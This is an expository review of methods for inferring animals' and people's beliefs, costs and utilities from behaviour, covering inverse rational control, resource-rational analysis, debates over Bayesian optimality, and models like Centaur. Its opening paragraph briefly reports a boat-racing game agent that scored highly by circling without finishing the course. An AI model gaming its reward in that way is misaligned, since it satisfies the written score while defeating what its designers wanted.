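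The problem matters for machines meant to learn what people want. When programmers write down a goal themselves, they often leave something out. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program for a boat-racing game that scored highly by crashing around in circles without finishing the course. Learning the goal from human behaviour might avoid such errors, but only if the machine can distinguish what people want from what they do by mistake. A machine that assumed people always choose well would conclude that a person who keeps losing at chess wants to lose, and might help them lose.

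People do recognise each other's mistakes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they make mistakes, and that a machine would need such assumptions too. They call these "normative" because nobody can derive them from observation alone.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) reports that researchers commonly add assumptions until only one reward function fits the data. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) accept that nothing can be learned without assumptions, but they object to assuming that the agent is perfect. Their method fixes some parts of the model and estimates the rest. For example, a researcher could assume that all doctors want their patients to recover, then estimate how flexible each doctor's decisions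 are and how optimistic their beliefs are.

Whether this is a good answer depends on the assumptions. In many animal experiments the assumptions are hard to dispute, since a thirsty rat presumably wants water, but they are harder to choose for the walkers on rough ground. Data from more environments or more experts narrows down the reward function only if researchers first assume how the agents make mistakes.

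### Fitting a subjective model step by step

Inverse modelling makes such assumptions explicit and then estimates what remains. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that an animal acts well by its own lights but may have false beliefs and private costs. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a family of subjective models and utility functions. Each member has its own parameters $\theta$, such as how often the agent thinks food appears and how much it dislikes travelling.
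2. Solve the POMDP for each $\theta$, to find the best policy for an agent with those beliefs and costs.
3. Calculate how probable the observed actions would be under that policy. The researcher can't see the agent's beliefs, so this means averaging over the beliefs it might have had.
4. Adjust $\theta$ until the observed actions are as probable as possible.

The third step needs some randomness, because a perfectly optimal agent would never make the small errors that real animals make. Wu and colleagues therefore let the agent choose action $a$ with belief $b$ with probability

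$$P(a\mid b,\theta)=\frac{e^{Q_\theta(b,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q_\theta(b,a')/\tau}},$$

where $Q_\theta(b,a)$ is the total reward that the agent expects after taking that action, and a larger $\tau$ means more random choices.

Suppose a forager hears three sounds, with likelihood ratios of 1, 2 and 4. It stays after the first two and flees after the third. Let the gain from staying safely be 5 and $\tau$ be 1. The table shows how probable these three choices are for three candidates.

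| Prior probability of a predator | Cost of staying if one is there | Probability of the observed choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 20 | 0.53 |
| 1/46 | 100 | 0.57 |
| 1/10 | 100 | about 3 in a billion |

The fit clearly rules out a forager that thinks predators are both common and very dangerous. It also slightly favours a forager with a prior of 1/46 over one with a prior of 1/10 and the lower cost, although the two would behave identically without randomness. This preference comes entirely from the formula for errors, which makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. If animals make errors in some other way, the preference is not evidence for either prior. A good computer fit can therefore obscure the fact that only an assumption about errors separates beliefs from costs.

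The second step is often the slowest, because the researcher may have to solve a difficult planning problem thousands of times. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) first train a neural network on the whole family of problems. The network maps the agent's belief and the parameters $\theta$ to an approximately optimal action, so the researchers can compare candidates without solving each problem from scratch. Straub and colleagues use a similar approach for throwing and sliding. Their network takes about 10 minutes to train, and analysing 60 trials then takes about 10 seconds.

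### Recovery from simulated agents

Researchers usually test these methods first on simulated agents, whose beliefs and utilities they already know. Wu and colleagues simulated an animal that travels between two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and coloured lights give unreliable hints about whether it is there. The animal's reward is 1 for food, −0.3 for opening a box, −0.4 for travelling from one box to the other, and 0.2 for each time step it rests between them.

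The simulated animal had several false beliefs. In one box, for example, food appeared with a probability of 0.15 per step and disappeared with a probability of 0.05, but the animal believed these figures were 0.20 and 0.10. Ignoring the lights, the chance that the box contains food three steps after the animal empties it is 37%, but the animal would put it at 44%, so it has a reason to come back too early. A lower cost of opening the box would have a similar effect, so the method had to use the whole pattern of visits to tell false beliefs from low costs. It recovered both the beliefs and the costs.

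Kwon and colleagues applied the approach to a virtual "firefly" task, in which an animal steers towards the place where a light has briefly appeared. An animal that stops short may overestimate its speed or want to save effort. Their method distinguishes the virtual world's true parameters from those the animal assumes, and estimates the assumed parameters together with the animal's rewards. Here too, the method recovered the parameters of simulated agents. The researchers planned to use it on real animals later.

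A harder problem arises when an agent acts to see better. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent in a room that is light on one side and dark on the other. The agent can judge its position well only near the light. To reach a target in the dark, it first moves towards the light, away from the target, to find out where it is, and then goes to the target. An observer might mistake this search for information for a preference for the light.

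To separate these explanations, Straub and colleagues gave the model one parameter for how quickly vision gets worse in the dark and another for how much the agent likes the light. They simulated 100 journeys by an agent that was indifferent to the light. Their method correctly estimated this preference as close to zero and attributed the detour to poor vision. An older method, which didn't model the agent's uncertainty, wrongly inferred that the agent liked the light. In simulated reaching movements, the new method's typical error in estimating a parameter was 11%, compared with 93% for the older one.

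These tests are fairly easy in one respect, because the simulated agent planned its movements with the same approximate procedure that the method assumed, and the researchers knew which parameters to estimate. Success shows that the data contain enough information to recover the parameters if the model is right, but a person may plan differently or care about something the model leaves out. Straub and colleagues also warn that ambiguous solutions will probably become more common as the number of unknown parameters grows.

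### Tests on real behaviour

Real people's true beliefs and utilities are unknown, so researchers have to judge estimates of them in other ways. Hahn and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people saw tilted patterns for between 20 milliseconds and one second and then reproduced the tilt. Shorter glimpses should make perception noisier. As the theory predicts, they could hardly distinguish between loss functions using 2,000 trials at a single duration, but could do so much better using the same number split between two very different durations.

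The pooled data from nearly 10,000 trials favoured a high exponent, such as 8, over squared error. These people apparently minded large errors far more than small ones, unlike people in the aiming experiments, where the best exponent was about 1.7. The fitted prior was almost flat, which matches the experiment, where no tilt was especially common. But people's precision was greatest for vertical and horizontal lines and closely followed how common each orientation is in photographs. This supports the suggestion that everyday experience affects the likelihood as well as the prior. The findings also depend heavily on the model, since the earlier study of tilted lines had found the same natural statistics in people's priors.

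Straub and colleagues fitted their model to people who threw bean bags, slid virtual pucks or produced a required force. One bean-bag thrower overshot near targets and undershot far ones, and the estimated prior was centred close to the actual average distance, about 2.15 metres. For one person sliding pucks, the researchers could not tell from the data which of seven cost functions applied. For one person producing forces, assuming different cost functions led to very different estimated priors. Mixed results are to be expected, because these experiments didn't vary perceptual noise in the way that had worked in simulation.

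Some of the best evidence that an inferred cost is real comes from Hoppe and Rothkopf's experiment on when people move their eyes, reviewed by Rothkopf and Hayhoe. Participants had to detect a brief event at one of two places on a screen. Each place had its own event duration, which stayed the same for 20 trials. Participants first divided their time equally between the places, then learned to look longer at the one with shorter events. This makes sense because a long event at the other place is likely to still be going on when they look back.

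Performance improved with practice when events were short, but got slightly worse when they were long. To find out why, the researchers started with an ideal observer whose sense of time was as imprecise as a person's, then added three features one at a time: the natural variation in how long people look at something, a penalty for each switch of gaze, and a minimum time for each look. The full model fitted best. In that model, the penalty for one switch was equivalent to losing about 1.55 percentage points of detection probability. Someone with this penalty would make an extra switch to raise the chance of detecting the event from 70% to 75%, but not from 90% to 91%. As people learned that events were long, they could therefore switch less often and miss slightly more events.

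The cost was estimated from the same behaviour it explains, but two results count against the concern that it just absorbs whatever the ideal observer gets wrong. The cost was about the same across participants and conditions, and the model also predicted how people's looking times changed as they learned, without any further adjustable parameters. We still don't know from these results what the cost consists of. It could be the effort of moving the eyes or of deciding to move them, or something else that happens with each switch. To find out, Rothkopf and Hayhoe suggest varying the distance between the two places, or giving people another mental task at the same time.

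Rothkopf and Hayhoe also review studies that fitted inverse models to continuous psychophysics experiments, in which people typically follow a moving target instead of answering separate questions. The models recovered each person's perceptual noise, movement noise and costs, as well as their false beliefs about the experiment. But according to Rothkopf and Hayhoe, nobody had applied such methods to extended natural tasks as of late 2025, and it was unclear whether the methods would work on such complicated data.

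### What breaks the ambiguity

An experimenter could tell the two foragers apart by adding a fixed amount to the loss each suffers from meeting a predator, as long as their beliefs stayed the same. Suppose both gain 5 from staying safely, so that their losses are 20 and 100, and the experimenter adds 20 to each loss. The threshold falls from 2.25 to 1.125 for the forager with the prior of 1/10, and from 2.25 to 1.875 for the one with the prior of 1/46. After a sound with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the first would flee and the other would stay. Doubling the losses wouldn't tell them apart, because it would lower both thresholds to 1.125.

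This works only if the experimenter knows how large the extra loss is compared with the gain, for instance because both are amounts of food. The change also mustn't alter what the animal believes. An animal that suddenly loses more food near predators may conclude that predators have become more common, and its threshold would then fall for both reasons.

Another way is to measure beliefs separately. If we knew that a forager's prior was 1/10, we could work out from its threshold of 2.25 that its cost ratio was 4. People can say what they believe, or they can choose between a prize they get if the event happens and the same prize with a known probability, such as one in ten. If the prize is worth the same to them whether or not the event happens, which was not true of Savage's convertible, the probability at which they don't mind which option they get should equal their belief, however much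 they value the prize. Where beliefs are hard to measure, it can help to measure something else, as it did when Acerbi and colleagues fixed the movement noise.

The most demanding test is to estimate beliefs and costs in one task and use them to predict behaviour in another, without refitting the model. If a forager thinks predators are rare, that belief should also affect how often it looks up while eating. The test can reject a model that only lists what an animal did, because such a model makes no prediction about a new situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's forager, which wants to starve but always plans for the opposite, behaves like a hungry forager in every task, so the test can't reject it and only an assumption about what animals want can rule it out.

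Few studies have attempted predictions of this kind, and the results vary. For only three of eight rats, discounting estimated from foraging predicted choices in another task better than a direct estimate did. A model of human navigation that Rothkopf and Hayhoe describe did better. It explains a task in which people walk to three objects in turn and then try to return to where the first one was. The model includes uncertainty about landmarks, errors in walking and an imperfect memory of the layout. With a single set of parameters, it predicted people's paths and errors in many conditions from three studies by different laboratories.

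The three navigation studies used much the same task, so they don't show whether the parameters would hold in a different task. A more demanding test could use the cost of switching gaze. Researchers could measure this cost for each person at a screen, separately measure how precisely that person judges heights and places their feet, and then use both to predict where the same person will look on a rocky path.

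## Is optimality still a useful standard?

In the gaze experiment, the ideal observer matched people's looking times best when the researchers gave it human limits, such as an imprecise sense of time and a penalty for each switch of gaze. Some researchers want to build limits like these into the definition of the optimum. Others would rather stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and find out what produces it. Neural networks trained on people's choices can also now predict behaviour quite well without calculating an optimum.

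### An optimum for a limited mind

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, ask what an agent should do given the machinery it has for processing information. They describe the agent as a machine $M$ that can make certain observations, take certain actions and run certain programs. The researcher also specifies the environments to which the agent has adapted, and a utility function for whole histories of observations and actions. The optimal program is then

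$$g^*=\arg\max_{g\in G_M} E\left[U(\text{history})\mid M,g\right],$$

where $G_M$ is the set of programs that the machine can run, and the average covers those environments and whatever happens by chance in them. Signal detection theory fits this description. The observer's noisy vision belongs to the machine, each possible cut-off is a program, and the best cut-off is the optimal program.

An agent can always reach this optimum, because the definition considers only programs that it can run. The researcher works out which program is best, so the agent doesn't have to. The program may look bad in an experiment that differs from the environment where the agent acquired it. For example, Anderson and Schooler argued that forgetting is a good policy because people become less likely to need a piece of information as time passes. If a memory test required old and new facts equally often, the same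 policy would look like a fault.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn the idea into a research method. They define the best heuristic, or simple decision rule, as

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H}\Big(E[u(\text{result})\mid h]-E[\text{cost}\mid h]\Big),$$

where $H$ contains the heuristics that the brain can carry out. The cost is the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and mental resources. A researcher describes the problem, proposes which mental operations people have and what each one costs, and finds the best algorithm built from those operations. The researcher then compares its predictions with behaviour, revises the assumptions if necessary and repeats the process. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, development and learning have already found good heuristics for most decisions. Since those processes are limited too,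 they don't expect the heuristics to be perfect.

Such a limit changes the optimum. Suppose someone chooses between two options by imagining possible outcomes. Each imagined outcome, or sample, favours the better option 70% of the time, and the person goes with the majority. With three samples, the person chooses correctly with probability $0.7^3+3(0.7^2)(0.3)=0.784$. If each sample takes one unit of time and acting takes $T$ units, a person who draws $n$ samples and is right with probability $p_n$ makes, on average, $p_n/(n+T)$ correct decisions per unit of time.

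| Samples | Chance of being right | Correct decisions per 100 units of time, $T=1$ | Correct decisions per 100 units of time, $T=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 35.0 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 19.6 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 13.9 | 3.35 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 10.9 | 3.24 |

When acting is quick, the person should rely on a single sample, even though it will be wrong 30% of the time. Three samples are better than one when $T$ is above about 15.7, and five are better than three when it is above about 26.6. With $T$ at 20, a person who takes one sample instead of three loses only about 2%, so practice would do little to teach them to take more.

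Lieder and Griffiths describe a similar analysis by Vul and colleagues, who used it to explain probability matching. If a light has appeared on the left in 70% of trials, someone who guesses by imagining the next trial once will guess left 70% of the time. Under Vul and colleagues' assumptions, one such sample is best if acting takes at most three times as long as sampling, and more samples are worthwhile when more is at stake. People do move from matching towards always choosing the better option as the payments rise.

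But a person who has noticed that left is more common could just remember to press left, which requires no samples. The explanation therefore works only if something stops people from using that strategy, and the matching can't be the evidence that something does.

Resource-rational analysis has also predicted a strategy that nobody had described before. Lieder and colleagues used a computer to search for the best way to choose between bets whose payoffs stay hidden until the participant clicks on them. If the stakes are low and one outcome is much more probable than the others, the best strategy is to check only each bet's payoff for that outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy on the kinds of problem where it is best, which is better evidence for the analysis than a good fit to existing data.

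In related work on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it takes. They agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time, so their high score doesn't mean they were following it.

### Which limits count?

In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths' article, Ma and Woodford object that researchers have formalised limited resources in several ways, which can lead to different optima. In the sampling example with $T$ at 20, three samples are best if only time matters. If time doesn't matter but each sample takes effort worth 2% of a correct decision, five are best, because $0.837-0.10$ is higher than $0.784-0.06$ for three or $0.874-0.14$ for seven. If neither time nor effort matters but the person can remember only seven samples, seven is best. A person who takes five samples therefore thinks too much, the right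 amount or too little, depending on which resource is scarce. Researchers still have to choose a utility function, and mental effort is harder to observe than food or money.

In another commentary on the article, Rahnev warns that the cycle of testing and revising makes the method too flexible to show that people are rational. For most laboratory tasks, a researcher can find some set of limits that makes behaviour look nearly optimal, whether or not those limits exist. Rahnev would accept a claim of rationality only if it rested on a model with no free parameters, and would test any newly proposed limit on independent data. The strict standard is also impossible to apply, because it requires a description of every environment that has shaped the person, including their ancestors' environments.

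Even so, Rahnev considers the method useful. Almost everyone will sprint 60 metres but jog 1,000. Measuring how quickly a runner's muscles tire helps explain why people jog the longer distance, even if they don't choose the best pace.

In *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, Colombo (2020) also accepts resource-rational analysis as a way to study the mind, but not as a standard for how people ought to reason. If a juror decides on a first impression because thinking is tiring, that explains the verdict but doesn't make it reasonable.

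Limits could also help when there are too many possible task structures to list. Lieder and Griffiths cite an analysis by Icard and Goodman in which it is often best to consider only the one to three most relevant variables. Wise, Emery and Radulescu (2024), in *Naturalistic reinforcement learning*, review similar accounts in which people represent a detail only if it would significantly change what they should do. On a rocky path, for example, they would represent the slope of the next stone but usually not its colour.

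This is a plausible account of how people manage in complicated surroundings. But a researcher needs a fuller model, one that includes the ignored variables, to calculate which ones are worth ignoring. An experimenter who built the task has that model, but a researcher following a walker along a natural path generally doesn't.

### The case for dropping optimality

The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that many Bayesian explanations are "just-so stories", because researchers can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the loss function after seeing the data until almost any behaviour looks optimal. Matt Jones and Bradley Love had similarly complained in 2011 that many Bayesian models have too little connection to mental processes or to measurements of the environment.

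The size-weight illusion illustrates this flexibility. When people lift a small and a large object of equal weight, the small one feels heavier. Large things usually weigh more, so a Bayesian observer who is unsure should judge the large one to be heavier. Mandelbaum and colleagues, commenting on Lieder and Griffiths, call this "anti-Bayesian". They describe a stranger version with three stacked boxes, one weighing 250 grams and the other two 30 grams each. People report that the heavy box alone feels heavier than all three together.

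A Bayesian could reply that people are judging density. If the boxes are the same size, the heavy one weighs 250 grams and the stack averages only about 103 grams per box, so the reports would be correct. Mandelbaum and colleagues doubt that existing Bayesian models of the illusion extend to this case. The density explanation needs independent evidence, for example from an experiment that changes the volume of the boxes but not their weight, because otherwise it only redescribes what people did.

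In a 2012 reply to Bowers and Davis, Griffiths and colleagues argued that Bayesian theory is a framework for building models. Experiments can refute a model with a particular prior, likelihood and cost function, but not the framework itself. They also said they weren't trying to show that people are optimal. They are right about individual models, as long as researchers can't change the prior whenever a prediction fails. Their argument is therefore strongest where researchers have measured the prior separately, as with tilted lines.

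Rahnev and Denison would end the dispute by dropping the question of whether people are optimal. They propose that researchers build observer models, giving equal attention to the likelihood, prior, cost function and decision rule, and test these models across many tasks. The optimal decision rule would be one hypothesis among several.

For example, suppose an observer with a $d'$ of 1 answers "right" on 59% of trials, although the dots go left and right equally often. She may believe that they go right 56% of the time and respond optimally given that belief. Or she may have no such belief and press "right" without looking on about 17% of trials. To find out, an experimenter can make the dots clear enough to raise her $d'$ to 4. If a false prior causes the bias, she should now answer "right" on only 50.3% of trials, because the prior matters less when the evidence is strong. If she presses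 without looking, the figure should stay at 59%. Either result would be more informative than the conclusion that she is suboptimal. This test wouldn't distinguish a false prior from an unusual cost function, which affects her cut-off in the same way.

Some commentators on Rahnev and Denison's article defended optimality. Their best argument is that an optimum lets researchers test what a behaviour is for. In Cashaback and colleagues' aiming experiment, for example, each possible goal implied a different correction. A model without an optimum could have described people's corrections afterwards but would have given no reason to expect them.

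Other commentators argued that apparent faults can disappear once the model includes the effort of neural processing or the tendency of natural events to persist. This defence is open to the just-so objection unless someone measures the effort or persistence separately. Another objection is that the debate is about the wrong problem, because outside the laboratory people mainly have to discover how the world is structured, not estimate a variable in a model they already have.

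In their response to the commentaries, Rahnev and Denison call behaviour sensible but not globally optimal. Their proposal still allows researchers to calculate an optimum, provided that they also test the other components and don't stop when one prediction succeeds. In a later commentary, Rahnev gives a reason to keep calculating it, which is that behaviour that consistently departs from the optimum may reveal an unknown limit.

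### Predicting choices from other choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, to predict each participant's next response in psychological experiments. For the training data, they transcribed 160 experiments into plain text, covering 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They called the resulting model Centaur.

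The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It assigned a geometric mean probability of 64% to the responses people made, compared with 57% for established cognitive models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared.

It also did well on some tasks that were not in its training data. That data included games with two slot machines and games with more than three, but none with exactly three. In a three-machine game, it gave people's choices a typical probability of 66%, compared with 38% for a cognitive model whose parameters came from a two-machine game.

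Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Researchers usually fit these models to each person separately, but here each model had one set of parameter values for everyone. Centaur can pick up individual habits because its input includes everything the participant has done so far in the experiment.

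Namazova and colleagues' main criticism is that good predictions don't guarantee realistic behaviour. Suppose a person makes 100 choices between two slot machines and switches once, after the better machine becomes the worse one. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be correct 98 times out of 99. If the same rule generates all the choices, it will never switch.

They therefore let Centaur play by itself. In a game where the better machine changed halfway through, some runs of Centaur never switched and others seemed to choose at random. In the "horizon task", people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not. In a card-sorting test that was not part of its training, it made many more errors than people do when the sorting rule changed.

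Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task by itself. It earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues' result can also be true, because players can earn similar amounts without adjusting to the number of choices left. But the horizon task is meant to measure that adjustment, so their result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use Centaur in place of participants. Their evidence from the game with the changing machines is weaker, because they compared Centaur with a simulated learner instead of with people.

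Bowers has criticised Centaur too. In tests, he and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that even a model that behaved like a person in such tests might not explain anything, because a model can predict behaviour successfully without explaining it.

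### From prediction to explanation

Binz and colleagues think that Centaur can help researchers find explanations. In their example, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. The language model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that participants chose the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule predicted choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur did.

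The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In all of them, people had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. They then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting the ratings and following the best expert. The new model predicted choices as well as Centaur did, and unlike Centaur it is simple enough to understand.

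An ideal observer suggests why people might choose this way. Suppose the experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Each rating should then count in proportion to the logarithm of that expert's odds of being right:

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}=2.20,\quad \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}=1.39,\quad \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}=0.85,\quad \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=0.41.$$

The best expert should outweigh the third and fourth together, whose ratings add up to 1.25, but should narrowly lose to the second and third together, whose ratings add up to 2.23. It is therefore sometimes correct to choose the product with fewer positive ratings.

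Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine heuristics rather than add up weighted ratings. But the weighted model they tested used weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so one expert could never outweigh two. A model with the ideal weights might have predicted the choices as well as the heuristics did. Centaur helped the researchers find the pattern, but the optimum provides a possible reason for it and a rival model to test.

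*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses networks with only a few units each, which makes them easier to interpret than Centaur. The units' activity summarises the subject's earlier choices and rewards. The researchers trained a separate network for each subject, using eight datasets from monkeys, rats, mice and people.

Networks with one to four units usually predicted animals' choices better than the 30-plus cognitive models they were compared with. In three human tasks, with about 900 to 2,000 participants each, networks with 5 to 20 units did best. Even a network with one or two units has about 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in the cognitive models. To check that the extra parameters weren't the only reason the networks did better, Ji-An and colleagues tested every model on choices it had not been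 fitted to.

The networks also predicted animals' choices better than ideal Bayesian observers that knew exactly how the task worked. Ji-An and colleagues take this as evidence that the animals were suboptimal. They were suboptimal by the experimenter's standard, but the comparison doesn't test whether they had a false model of the task and could still be choosing well given that model.

Because the networks had so few units, the researchers could plot how each outcome changed a network's preferences. In most learning models, an option that repeatedly goes unrewarded loses value until it is worth nothing. In a network fitted to one monkey, the unrewarded option's value instead moved towards the other option's value, so repeated failure left the monkey undecided. When the researchers added this feature to an ordinary learning model, it predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network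 did.

The finding is specific enough to test in other animals, but it doesn't explain why a monkey would learn this way. In this task one option was always better than the other, so when one failed repeatedly, the monkey should have come to prefer the other. Perhaps monkeys expect that both options can get worse at the same time, as two fruit trees might at the end of a season. Researchers could test that explanation by working out how a monkey with this expectation should behave and comparing that with the network.

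The method also requires a lot of data, as the networks needed between 500 and 3,000 choices per animal before they did better than the cognitive models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this number by training a large network on many subjects and then using it to train a small one for each individual. They add that the improvements were sometimes modest and that the approach may be hard to extend to more complex tasks.

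### Many ways to do well

An animal can also do well without following anything like the optimal strategy. Ma and Hermundstad (2024), in *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions*, simulated a forager that chooses between two ports. One port gives a reward 55% of the time and the other 5%, and these probabilities have a 5% chance of swapping at each step. A forager that chooses at random gets a reward on 30% of its attempts. One that repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure ("win-stay, lose-go") gets a reward on about 38%. An ideal Bayesian forager, which keeps track of which port is probably better, gets a reward on about 45%.

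Ma and Hermundstad examined every distinct program with up to five internal states. Each state specifies which port to try, and the outcome determines which state comes next. Of the 268,536 programs, 4,230 did better than win-stay, lose-go, but only 58 of these worked by approximating the Bayesian forager's beliefs. A small change to a successful program usually produced another successful one, so two animals could learn quite different rules and still do well.

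A program counts as good in the study if it beats win-stay, lose-go, so some of the 4,230 may be much closer to 38% than to 45%. We also can't infer from the proportion of Bayesian programs how likely a real animal is to use one, since evolution and learning don't select programs at random. But the result shows that good performance is poor evidence for a Bayesian strategy. If a researcher compares an animal only with the ideal forager and win-stay, lose-go, the animal's actual rule will probably not be among the candidates.

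### Which approach for which question?

If there are data on thousands of earlier choices from similar conditions, a trained network will probably give the best forecast of how long a rat will keep pressing a lever before it moves on. Its accuracy can also show how much of the rat's behaviour is predictable, and therefore how much a simpler model misses. But if the journey to the next lever usually takes 10 to 30 seconds and a researcher changes it to five minutes, the network has no training data on such long journeys. The marginal value theorem at least predicts that the rat will stay longer at the current lever.

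To find out why one rat overstays more than another, it is more useful to test the components separately. The two rats may differ in how well they judge time, how much they dislike waiting or how randomly they leave, and a single optimality score would hide the difference. Separate tests are also more useful for changing behaviour, since correcting beliefs won't help a person whose beliefs are already right but who has an unusual dislike of waiting.

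A redefined optimum is most useful for explaining why rats would have such a rule. For that, the researcher has to measure the rat's limits in a separate task and have good evidence about the conditions to which evolution or learning has adapted it. If the only evidence for a limit is that it makes the long stays look optimal, the researcher would learn more by testing the components.
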